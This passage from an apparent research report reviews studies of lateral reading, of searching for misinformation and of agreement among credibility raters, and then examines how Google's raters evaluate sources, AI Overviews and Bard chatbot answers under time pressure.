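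The largest trial took place in a Midwestern school district. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues described it in a 2021 preprint, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, and a journal published the study in April 2022. Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025), an article by developers of the programme, gives the location as Lincoln, Nebraska. *Measuring what matters* analyses tests taken by one biology teacher's ninth-grade students, mainly to find out how well the tests worked.

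| Study | Students | Teaching | Timing of the final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodsky and colleagues | 136 taught, 94 not | Six class sessions and three online assignments | About two weeks after the last lessons | Taught students searched and answered correctly on 1.07 of 4 problems, against 0.03 for the others |
| Breakstone and colleagues | 87 taught, no comparison group | Four one-hour online modules | Within the same five-week course | Average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13 |
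| Wineburg and colleagues | 271 taught, 228 not | Six lessons of about an hour over three months | End of the semester | Taught students' scores doubled and rose more than the others' |
| *Measuring what matters* | 109 taught, no comparison group | Five one-hour lessons over a school year | After all five lessons | Share trying to read laterally rose from 7% to 61% |

A few hours of teaching made students much more likely to search, but many still did not reach the right answer. Brodsky and colleagues estimated that being in a taught section multiplied the odds of searching and answering a problem correctly by 36, after adjusting for homework, the instructor and other differences. The plausible range is wide, from 7 to 185, and the estimate is so large partly because untaught students almost never succeeded. Among taught students, 39% still did not succeed on any of the four problems.

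The taught students did best on a suspicious news story, which 44% of them investigated and judged correctly. They did worst on a problem about the source of some information, such as a video about coal technology from the National Mining Association, where only 14% succeeded. Students could often find a fact-checking article that settled whether a news story was true, but for the video they had to work out how far a mining group's interests should lower their trust. This problem was probably the closest to reputation research, because a rater has to make the same kind of judgement about a business that is neither fraudulent nor impartial.

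Breakstone and colleagues also found that searching did not always lead to good judgments. One of their test questions asked about a website that rejected the scientific consensus on climate change and had received money from fossil fuel companies. Before the lessons, 3 of the 87 students left the site to investigate it, and afterwards 67 did. But only 36 of those 67 gave good reasons for doubting the site. The others trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. In *Measuring what matters*, some students learned that ExxonMobil had funded such a site and counted this in its favour.

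In the Lincoln trial, students who received the lessons still earned only half of the possible points, according to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022). Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the study. The trial's teachers also received special training, and good teaching seems to matter. In the civics course, one instructor's students had about four times the odds of success of another's, although all the instructors had prepared together.

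Students' knowledge was a poor guide to what they did. Before the civics lessons, they correctly answered 74% of questions about how the media work. When asked how often they checked information in ways that amount to lateral reading, their average answer was between "sometimes" and "often". But only 7% searched and answered correctly on at least one of the four problems. After the lessons, students who knew more about the media were not reliably more likely to succeed. How well Google's raters do on their test on the guidelines could also be a poor guide to what they do when rating.

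*Measuring what matters* argues that a test using screenshots can't show whether someone would look elsewhere, because they can only react to what the screenshot shows. The researchers instead used live websites and let students search freely. They also wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers reflected common mistakes, such as trusting any page on a university's website. These questions are quicker to mark, but a student can choose the right explanation without having searched.

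It is unclear how long the improvement lasts. Brodsky and colleagues tested students only about two weeks after the lessons, and neither they nor Breakstone and colleagues could say whether students would keep searching later or outside class. Raters do this work every week, which could strengthen the habit, but they also have a reason to stop searching if they are timed and nobody checks.

### When searching makes people believe false stories

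*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether the central claims of popular news articles were true. The researchers asked some participants to search online first, and had panels of professional fact checkers judge the same articles. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to call a false or misleading article true, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

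In one experiment, people judged an article before searching and again afterwards. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. Aslett and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same articles three to five months later, when fact checkers had had more time to publish corrections. Searching still increased belief by 6.6 points.

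The fifth experiment helps explain why. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results, and the researchers rated those sources using NewsGuard, which scores the reliability of news websites. When people searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable source, compared with 15% when they searched about true ones. Searching increased belief in false articles among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sources, but had no detectable effect among those who saw only very reliable ones.

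This pattern fits the theory of "data voids", topics for which a search engine finds plenty of unreliable material and little credible material. A false story may use a phrase that serious newspapers don't use but like-minded websites copy from one another. Someone who searches for the phrase then finds sites that seem to confirm the story independently.

One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. When participants' searches included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". More generally, 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search using the headline or web address.

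The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Aslett and colleagues randomly chose who would search, but not which results the searchers saw. People who chose poor search terms might have been easier to mislead anyway. The main finding also weakened when the researchers kept only the false articles on which the fact checkers had agreed more clearly. In two of four experiments it was no longer statistically significant, although the effect was still in the same direction.

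Google's suggested queries should avoid part of the problem, because they search for the website instead of the headline and exclude the website's own pages. But a rater who uses them to research an obscure website might still find mostly allied websites that repeat its stories. Even after Aslett and colleagues left the original article out of the results, 57% of searches for a false article's headline or address returned an unreliable source. They did not test searches for a website's homepage address, which Google suggests.

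### When searching helps

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, studied people whose work was closer to a rater's. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate how misleading 368 news articles were on a scale from 1 to 7. One group only read the articles. A second group had to search for evidence and submit their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found. A third group reviewed links that the searchers had submitted. Liberal, moderate and conservative workers supplied equal numbers of ratings for each article.

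The researchers compared these ratings with those of four experienced journalists. They measured a group's accuracy by how closely its average ratings matched a single journalist's, compared with how closely the other journalists' ratings did.

| Measure | Read only | Searched | Reviewed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among workers (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
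| Correlation of one worker with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Both kinds of research improved the ratings. Without research, even the average rating from 54 workers could not match two journalists, so adding more quick opinions was a poor substitute for looking up evidence. This matters to Google because it also relies on combining many ratings.

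The workers who reviewed links agreed with each other most, but large groups of them were less accurate than large groups of workers who had done their own searches. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who saw the same few links made the same mistakes, which averaging could not remove. Separate searches led to more varied mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Vendors that ask raters to debate their disagreements should therefore have them search separately first.

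Some of the improvement may have come from differences between the groups of workers rather than from searching. Of the workers assigned to search, 28% passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read, so the searchers who passed may have been more diligent. The journalists also had to search before rating, which could have brought their ratings closer to those of workers who did the same. Facebook funded the study, and Resnick had been a paid consultant to the company.

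### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments used similar material, and some of the articles in Resnick and colleagues' study came from an earlier project by Aslett and several of his co-authors. Timing could explain part of the difference, because Resnick's workers rated articles weeks or months after publication, but it can't explain all of it, since Aslett and colleagues still found harm several months after publication.

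More importantly, the two studies measured different things. Aslett and colleagues looked separately at false articles, while Resnick and colleagues measured how well workers ranked all the articles, true and false. Searching can improve the overall ranking and still make some false stories more believable. In Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, searching raised belief in true articles by 15 points and in false ones by 10.7 points. If those figures applied to 95 true articles and 5 false ones, a person who searched would, on average, believe about 14 more true articles and about 0.5 more false ones. Their overall accuracy would improve, although they would be worse at spotting false articles.

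The instructions also differed. Resnick's workers had to name the best evidence they found, which may have made them compare sources. Most of Aslett's participants received only general encouragement to search. Aslett and colleagues note that some courses teach much more than this, and they say lateral reading deserves further testing. Their findings are strong evidence against just telling people to "look it up" but much weaker evidence against teaching them how to search.

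Searching can also reduce belief in false material. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports an experiment in which 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online. Their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants had already doubted the videos, and reliable information about the pandemic was plentiful. However, Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in popular false articles about COVID-19.

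### Researching a claim and researching a source

Aslett's participants mostly researched whether a claim was true, as did Resnick's workers, who had to find evidence for or against an article. The fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's website tasks researched who was making the claim and whether that source had earned trust, as Google's raters do when they research a reputation.

A search about a claim can fail because the claim may be only hours old, and the people spreading it may be the only ones who have written about it. An organisation has usually existed for longer, so journalists and critics have had time to examine it. The College had been publishing for 15 years when Wineburg and McGrew released their paper, and its Wikipedia entry linked to several critical reports. One search about a source can also settle doubts about many of its pages, while each claim needs its own search.

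But a new website, like a new claim, may have little or no record, and a good source can still publish something false. In either case, the rater has to research the claim itself, preferably in sources already known to be reliable. If the rater uses a general search instead, the "engineered famine" example suggests describing the subject in neutral words rather than the page's own phrases.

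## Whether raters agree about sources

An employer auditing raters needs a standard to compare them with. Most of the experiments on searching used the judgement of fact checkers or journalists, which works only if these experts agree. They mostly agree about which news websites are very good or very bad, but much less about those in between. Researchers have hardly studied websites that don't publish news.

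### Expert ratings of news websites

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 websites.

| Source of the ratings | Websites rated | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Nine criteria for credibility and transparency |
| Lasser's research team | 4,767 | Lists from media and fact-checking organisations |
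| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Factual accuracy and bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | A list of unreliable websites only |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Analysts with left, right and centre views rate articles |
| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 | How much they trust each website |

Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of sets of ratings. A correlation is 1 if two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so most experts ranked websites in a similar order, although the lowest correlation is fairly weak.

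The six sets are also not fully independent. The Iffy index lists websites that Media Bias/Fact Check has rated low, and Lasser's team drew on lists by other fact-checkers. Some of the agreement may come from the same judgement appearing twice.

Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single score from 0 to 1, called **PC1**. Most websites had ratings from only some of the six sources, so the researchers first used a statistical model to estimate the missing ones. They then found the weighted combination of ratings that captured the most variation between websites, known as the first principal component. Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05. The published score leaves out NewsGuard, which does not allow others to publish combined ratings that include its own.

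The first principal component (PC1) captured 68% of the variation in the ratings, but this may overstate how much experts agree. The eight fact-checkers rated only 60 websites, so the researchers used a model to estimate their ratings of more than 11,000 others. The model produced several versions of the estimates, and the researchers chose the one in which the rating sets correlated most strongly. Some of the ratings they combined were also averages of other ratings. However, they tested the method on simulated data and found that it recovered missing ratings fairly well.

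Experts disagree more about some websites than others. All six sets of ratings gave the *New York Times* at least 0.81. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. An auditor could fairly mark a rater wrong for calling the *New York Times* untrustworthy, but would have trouble deciding on the right answer for Common Dreams.

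Expert ratings seem fairly stable over time. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, found that NewsGuard's ratings had changed little overall since 2022. Their study covered more than 11,000 sources in nine countries, according to *NewsGuard* (2025), an article by the Complexity Science Hub, where several of them work. But the researchers warned against reducing the score to "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy", because the number of untrustworthy sources can then change a lot as NewsGuard updates its database. An audit that marks ratings only as right or wrong could have the same problem with websites near the dividing line.

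A single score also hides differences within a website. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the sources that an AI system cited in Icelandic. They flagged links to Vísir, a mainstream news portal, eight times. Every Vísir page they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. Google asks its raters to research a website's reputation for the topic of the page, and an auditor can't use PC1 to check whether they got that right.

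### How to measure agreement

Correlation measures whether two raters put websites in the same order, but not whether they choose the same ratings. If one rater always rates websites one step lower than the other, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

The simplest alternative is raw agreement, the share of websites that both raters give the same rating. This can be misleading when nearly all the websites deserve the same rating, because two raters who call almost everything acceptable will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a bad website.

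**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means raters agree perfectly, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: unacceptable | Total |
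|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Rater A: unacceptable | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

1. The raters agree on 89 + 1 = 90 websites, so the observed agreement is 0.90.
2. Each rater calls 94% of the websites acceptable. By chance, both would do so for 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of them, and both would choose "unacceptable" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Chance agreement is therefore 0.8872.
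3. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11.

The raters agree 90% of the time, but kappa is close to zero. This is because, as the table shows, at least one rater objected to 11 of the websites but both objected to only one. If they had instead agreed on 45 good websites and 45 bad ones, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

Einarsson and colleagues encountered this problem. When two or more of their reviewers judged whether an answer was free of invented information, they gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but a multi-rater version of kappa was negative. Nearly all the verdicts were favourable, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

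The researchers therefore used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and does not drop sharply when one label dominates. For the 100 websites above, AC1 would be about 0.89. Both figures are correct. AC1 is high because the raters usually give the same answer, while kappa is low because they rarely pick out the same bad websites. For an employer worried about fraud, kappa is more useful than AC1, and the table itself is more useful than either.

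Many studies use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement. It works with any number of raters and can give less weight to a disagreement between High and Highest than to one between Lowest and Highest, which would suit Google's Page Quality scale.

### Lay raters and experts

Google's raters are not experts in most of the topics they judge, so it matters whether ordinary people agree with experts. Pennycook and Rand (2019) surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans about how much they trusted 60 news outlets, of which 20 were mainstream, 22 were highly partisan and 18 published fake news. They also recruited the eight fact-checkers whose ratings Lin and colleagues later used. The public's average ratings, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings.

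This agreement is impressive, but many of the outlets were easy to judge. It came largely from the very low ratings that both groups gave to partisan and fake news sites, as Nieman Lab (2019) reported, and the groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. MIT News likewise noted that the public's ratings would be less useful for choosing the best sources.

Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, found a similar pattern with individual articles. They asked 49 students (mostly of journalism and media), 26 freelance workers, three climate scientists and three journalists to rate the credibility of the same 50 popular articles about climate and the environment. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group.

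| Group | All 50 articles | 24 articles from politically centrist outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Freelance workers | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Scientists | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Journalists | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The journalists agreed strongly overall but hardly at all about the centrist outlets. They may not have been careless with those articles, because they rated most of them highly, and small differences lower alpha more when all the ratings are similar. Still, a high alpha for a mixed set of websites is weak evidence of how well raters agree on the ordinary ones. The exact figures are also uncertain because each expert group had only three people.

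Averaging the ratings of about 15 lay people produced a correlation of 0.87 with the journalists but only 0.72 with the scientists, and increasing the group to 25 did not improve the match with the scientists. In their written explanations, journalists put more weight on the publication's reputation, while scientists put more on the article's accuracy and evidence. Lay people may find reputation easier to judge than scientific evidence, which might explain why they matched the journalists better. If so, a team of raters could agree well with each other and with journalists about a health website and still miss medical errors that a doctor would notice.

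Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used harder material in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook supplied articles that its systems had selected as possibly misleading, widely shared, or about civic or health topics, and the researchers chose 207. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 lay participants each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening lines alone, without searching, and spent about 36 seconds on each.

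The fact-checkers often disagreed. When they had to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", all three gave the same answer for 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and each gave a different answer for the remaining 9%. Kappa was 0.38. Allen and colleagues discussed some of the differences with the fact-checkers and concluded that the fact-checkers had good reasons to disagree and had not been careless.

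The fact-checkers' accuracy scores correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average score from 22 lay people who could see the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66. This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three experts' scores is steadier than one expert's score, so the higher correlation does not by itself show that a crowd can do without research. As with Resnick and colleagues' workers, a crowd that does no research can match one expert much more easily than it can match several.

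The crowd did best when the fact-checkers were unanimous. It scored a true article higher than one that was not true at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had all agreed about the articles, but only 74% to 78% of the time when they had not. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) also found that crowd workers' average ratings of the truth of statements rose with the experts' ratings.

AI models also have trouble with outlets of medium credibility. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, asked three 2024 models to classify news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The models agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of the outlets it rated high or low in credibility. Of the outlets it rated medium, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash split almost evenly. The models had only two labels,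 so some of this disagreement was unavoidable.

### What agreement can hide

Measures such as kappa correct for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that comes from making the same mistake. If two raters skip the reputation search and both rate a fraudulent shop highly because they like its photographs, kappa still treats their agreement as real. If they rate every website in the sample acceptable, kappa can't be calculated, because the agreement expected by chance is 100%.

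Raters who do search can also make the same mistake, for instance by all believing a flattering article that a company paid for. Shared evidence is probably why Resnick and colleagues' link reviewers agreed so well but were less accurate in large groups.

A third possibility is that raters consistently answer the wrong question. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyses ratings of computer-written summaries of articles. One crowd worker's ratings predicted those of the other workers fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.62. But ratings from a panel of three experts barely predicted the workers' ratings, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. The workers' ratings varied with the article but not with the system that had summarised it, so the workers may have been judging the article instead of the summary. Website raters could make a similar mistake, for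 example by agreeing on how professional a shop looks when the question is whether to trust it.

### Three ways to audit raters

An employer can check raters' work by giving them tasks with known answers, having a second person rate the same page, or reviewing a record of their searches. Google has not said how much it relies on each method. The methods differ most in how they handle mistakes that several raters make.

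| What happened | Known-answer task | Second rating | Review of recorded searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters skipped the search and trusted a fraudulent shop | Reveals the mistake if the answer is based on research | Misses it, because the raters agree | Reveals that neither searched |
| Both raters believed the same paid article | Reveals the mistake if the person who set the answer found better evidence | Misses it | Reveals it if the reviewer recognises the article as publicity |
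| A rater recognised a famous hospital and did not search | Misses it, because the rating is right | Misses it | Reveals it |
| One rater found complaints that the other missed | Shows who was right | Shows only that they differ | Shows why they differ |

Of the three, only **known-answer tasks** directly measure whether a rating is right, but someone has to establish the answers first. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for sources cited in AI answers. Two experts labelled each source independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If the experts disagreed too often, the researchers revised the instructions. *NewsBench* (2026) reports that one round of revision raised agreement on the type of source from an alpha of 0.74 to 0.82.

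On a new set of about 150 sources, two experts reached an alpha of 0.83 when they sorted sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic. On whether a government controlled each source, alpha was 0.69, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.67 and down from 0.93 on an earlier set. Few sources in the new set were under state control, so a few disagreements could lower alpha considerably. These results are encouraging, but sorting sources by type is probably easier than deciding whether to trust them. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that another panel might have chosen different answers.

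The choice of tasks matters as much as the answers. Suppose that 5% of pages look much better than their reputations. A random set of 20 known-answer tasks would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no such page. In that case, a rater who never searched could get full marks. Goldfarb and colleagues included extra examples of rare categories, and an employer could likewise add extra fraudulent websites that look respectable. The set would also need honest websites that look amateurish, because otherwise raters could learn to distrust anything that seemed to be a test.

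Allen and colleagues warn against treating a single fact-checker's rating as the truth. Their three fact-checkers were unanimous on only about half of the articles, so an employer who required unanimity would have had to discard the rest. Accepting a range of ratings for the disputed articles and asking raters to explain their choice would be fairer. The accepted answers also go out of date, as reused ratings do.

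Second ratings don't require a known correct answer, so an employer can use them on any page. They work well for finding careless mistakes and instructions that people interpret differently. But they are a poor way to find out whether raters search, and they produce few useful cases when bad pages are rare. If 5% of pages are deceptive, only about five of every 100 pages rated twice will show whether raters can detect deception. Second ratings would reveal more if the second rater had to search independently and submit evidence.

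**Reviewing recorded searches** is the only one of the three methods that shows whether a rater looked for outside evidence. Researchers have already collected similar information. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, required crowd workers to provide evidence for their judgements of statements about COVID-19, and Resnick and colleagues collected workers' search terms as well as links. A reviewer can also use recorded searches to see what kind of help a rater needs.

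However, raters who know someone checks their searches might run one of Google's suggested queries, open a result and rate the page by its appearance anyway. Reviewers can also fall for the same paid article as the rater, and reading search records takes time. An employer could save time by reviewing only the searches behind wrong answers on tasks with known answers, plus a small random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because raters who skip the search still get most ratings right.

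### Where the evidence is thin

Almost all of this research concerns news. Google's raters also judge shops, clinics, charities and hobby sites, but none of these studies measured how often two people who research a shop's reputation reach the same conclusion. Lists of rated news websites can't supply the missing evidence, because they leave out many of the sites Google shows. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that PC1 covered only 60.4% of the sources cited in AI Overviews and 48.6% of ordinary first-page results. Most of the missing websites were social platforms and companies' own sites.

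Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* extends Lin and colleagues' approach to 24,000 websites in more than 100 countries, including some that are not news sites. But it scores some of these by a simple rule. According to its technical appendix, it gave the highest possible score to all 892 university websites it took from a ranking of the world's leading universities. A high academic ranking is some evidence of quality, but students and staff can publish all sorts of things on a university's website.

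Small websites are a problem because many have no rating. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of websites with known credibility problems, comes with a warning to treat any website missing from it as unknown, not as reliable. Lin and colleagues counted every website missing from the Iffy index as reliable for that set, which gave whatdoesitmean.com the top score there even though the fact-checkers had given it zero.

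Asking ordinary people doesn't solve this because, as Allen and colleagues point out, they overwhelmingly distrust publishers they haven't heard of. This distrust helps a crowd reject obscure fake news sites, but it also penalises honest small ones. Google tells raters to treat a small website's lack of reputation as neither good nor bad, so a rater who follows the guidelines could be right to disagree with the crowd.

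Coverage is also poor in much of the world. NewsGuard mainly rates outlets in North America and Western Europe, and *Friends as Sensors* (2026) found genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India among the most widely shared websites that NewsGuard had not rated. Pennycook and Rand, Bhuiyan and colleagues, and Allen and colleagues all recruited their lay raters in the United States. Einarsson and colleagues' Icelandic study is a rare exception, but only 82 of its 449 answers had scores from more than one reviewer. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of those, too few to estimate how reliably they would agree about which sources to trust.

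## How generative answers are rated

Google's raters score AI Overviews, but the guidelines don't require them to research an overview's sources. Reputation research is required only for Page Quality ratings, and the AI Overview examples that Google added in September 2025 have only Needs Met ratings. Other contract workers rate Google's AI answers under separate instructions that Google has not published. Reporters who obtained some of those instructions found short deadlines and a rule that a quick web search was enough.

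### The new examples

Google (2025) had issued its previous edition in January. The September edition has six Needs Met examples that the January one lacked.

| Query | Rating | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| how tall was julia child | Fully Meets | The result gives the complete and correct fact and is easy to read |
| how much does a camel cost | Moderately Meets | It is a helpful start, but leaves out much that a user in Las Vegas might want to know |
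| djokovic fastest serve speed | Slightly Meets | It gives only "over 200 km/h", not the record speed |
| monmouth il which county | Slightly Meets | The page is trustworthy and accurate, but readers have to infer the county |
| non-dairy options at two named ice cream shops | Fails to Meet | It mentions one option at one shop, so the user can't compare them |
| how long is oppenheimer movie | Fails to Meet | The page quotes an actor who only thinks the film is almost three hours long |

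In *Google quality raters now rate AI Overviews*, Haynes (2025) identified three of the new examples as AI Overviews, one rated Slightly Meets and two rated Fails to Meet. Google's written explanations don't use the term "AI Overview", but the explanation for an example about camels calls the result "the overview", so that example may be a fourth.

Search Engine Roundtable noted that the AI Overview examples resemble Google's older ones for featured snippets and knowledge panels, the short extracts and fact boxes on its results pages. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that the update "makes no change to our rating guidance". Raters therefore judge an AI Overview by the same rules as any other box of information.

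Those rules suit an answer about Julia Child's height, a single fact a rater can look up, but they are harder to apply to an answer that makes ten claims and draws on several websites. None of the six new examples concerns health, money or another clear YMYL topic, where a mistake would matter most.

In the ice cream example, raters learn to penalise an answer that omits one of two shops, but the omission is easy to spot because the query names both. A parent who asks about a baby's fever doesn't know what a complete answer would contain, and the rater may not know either.

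In the *Oppenheimer* example, the rater comes closest to judging a source, because they have to notice that the actor is unsure. This requires reading the page carefully but not searching elsewhere.

The Monmouth example shows why a page's Needs Met rating is a poor guide to its value as evidence. The page praises Monmouth College as an asset to Warren County, so a person who wants to know the county has to infer it. An AI model could make that inference for the reader, so the page would be a good source for a generative answer.

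### What reputation research covers

"Special content result block" is Google's name for a result that shows information directly on the results page. An AI Overview fits that description. Raters examine different things in such a block depending on which rating the task requires.

| Rating requested | The answer's text | The linked pages | Reputation research required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs Met, if most users would not click a link | Yes | No | No |
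| Needs Met, if some or many users would click | Yes | The rater may consider how helpful they are | No |
| Block Content Needs Met | Yes | The rater must not open them | No |
| Landing Page Needs Met | No | Yes | No |
| Page Quality | No | Yes | Yes |

Raters therefore have to do reputation research for a cited page only if the task also asks for a Page Quality rating of that page, and they never have to do it for the answer itself. Google tells raters that they "may or may not" have to give a Page Quality rating for a block with links, and it has not said how often AI Overview tasks ask for one.

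Leaving the answer out of reputation research makes some sense, because Google publishes AI Overviews and researching Google's reputation would tell a rater almost nothing about whether a particular answer was right. But the rater could research the publisher of each cited page.

Under the standard instructions, raters ignore the linked pages if most users would be satisfied without opening them. The more complete an answer seems, the less reason a rater has to check its sources, so a confident answer based on a bad website could get less scrutiny than a thin one based on a good website.

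Needs Met raters must also consider accuracy. Before rating a specific fact Fully Meets, they must check that it is accurate and that experts agree on it, where such agreement exists. A medical result can be rated Highly Meets only if it reflects well-established medical consensus, unless the user clearly wants an alternative view. In one example, raters check a phone number for Air Canada against the airline's own website and rate the result Fails to Meet because the number is wrong. Harmfully misleading or untrustworthy content also gets that rating unless the user was looking for it.

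These rules direct the rater's attention to the claim, but experiments by Aslett and colleagues showed that searching for a false claim can make people believe it. The rules don't tell the rater to find out who is behind each linked page, or whether the page supports the sentence next to the link, though a careful rater would probably look into some sources along the way.

Google also tells raters not to penalise a special content block for being out of date, because they may rate a task hours or days after it was created. This rule makes sense for weather and share prices, but a rater who applied it too broadly might excuse an AI Overview that recommended a medicine years after it was withdrawn.

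Google's own description of the guidelines fits this reading. In a February submission to Britain's competition regulator, Google (2026) wrote that the guidelines set out the criteria it uses "to evaluate the quality of webpages" and explain, among other things, how to assess a website's reputation. The description doesn't mention AI Overviews. Google also told the regulator that it releases a new version of the guidelines at least once a year, so one may be due.

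### Instructions for rating chatbot answers

The guidelines allow individual tasks to have their own instructions, and Google has used separate instructions for its chatbot. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes documents given to people who rated Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Alba spoke to six contract workers, who said they began receiving AI tasks as early as January 2023. Their employers included Appen, which also supplied search raters.

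Raters judged whether an answer was helpful by six criteria, including how specific, fresh and coherent it was. They often had to decide whether it contained verifiable evidence. They also had to check it for "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", using only what they already knew or a "quick web search". The instructions included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

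In one example, an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early. The instructions called this mistake minor, which is consistent with how Google's search guidelines treat trivial mistakes about celebrities. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, was more concerned. She told Alba that the chatbot was "getting main facts wrong" and that such answers could look correct when they were not.

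A wrong film date hurts nobody, and a rater with limited time should spend it on more serious claims. But a small error can be a sign that the model is also fabricating more important claims, and a rater who ignores the error might not look for them.

One of the more serious examples dealt with the evidence a rater could use to work out the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The rater must choose between medical sources, and a quick search is a weak basis for that choice.

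Alba reports no instruction to research a source's reputation. The workers said they didn't know where the answers came from, so they could not have researched who wrote them either. One answer began with a phrase about a September 2021 knowledge cutoff that people associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google replied that it did not train Bard on ChatGPT data.

### Deadlines and unfamiliar subjects

Some Bard tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes. Ed Stackhouse, the Appen worker who also spoke to NPR, warned in a letter to Congress that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He told Alba that an automated system flagged workers who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for reviewing its employees' performance.

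Workers at GlobalLogic, another company that supplies raters to Google, had more time per task. A *Guardian* report from September 2025, which Casilli quotes, describes a rater whose limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 after about six months. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words or more, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

Another GlobalLogic worker, whose projects included Gemini and AI Overviews, said a task consisted of a prompt and two sample responses. If each response has 500 words and the rater reads 250 words a minute, reading both takes four minutes. A 15-minute limit would leave 11 minutes to check them and choose the ratings.

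Raters also have to judge answers on subjects they don't understand. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for GlobalLogic's raters, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the old and new wording. Raters could previously skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to assess the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

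One contractor objected that skipping tasks was supposed "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". The published search guidelines are closer to this view, since they let raters release tasks they cannot judge.

Google told Engadget that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters scored only what they understood and could still comment on things like formatting. This is reasonable if Google keeps scores for formatting separate from scores for accuracy. If it combines them, a well-formatted answer with a wrong dose could get high scores from several raters who never judged the dose. Google did not explain how it combines the scores.

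The new rule would be easier to defend if raters also had to research the sources an answer cites, which they could do without medical training. The reports on the December guidance mention no such step.

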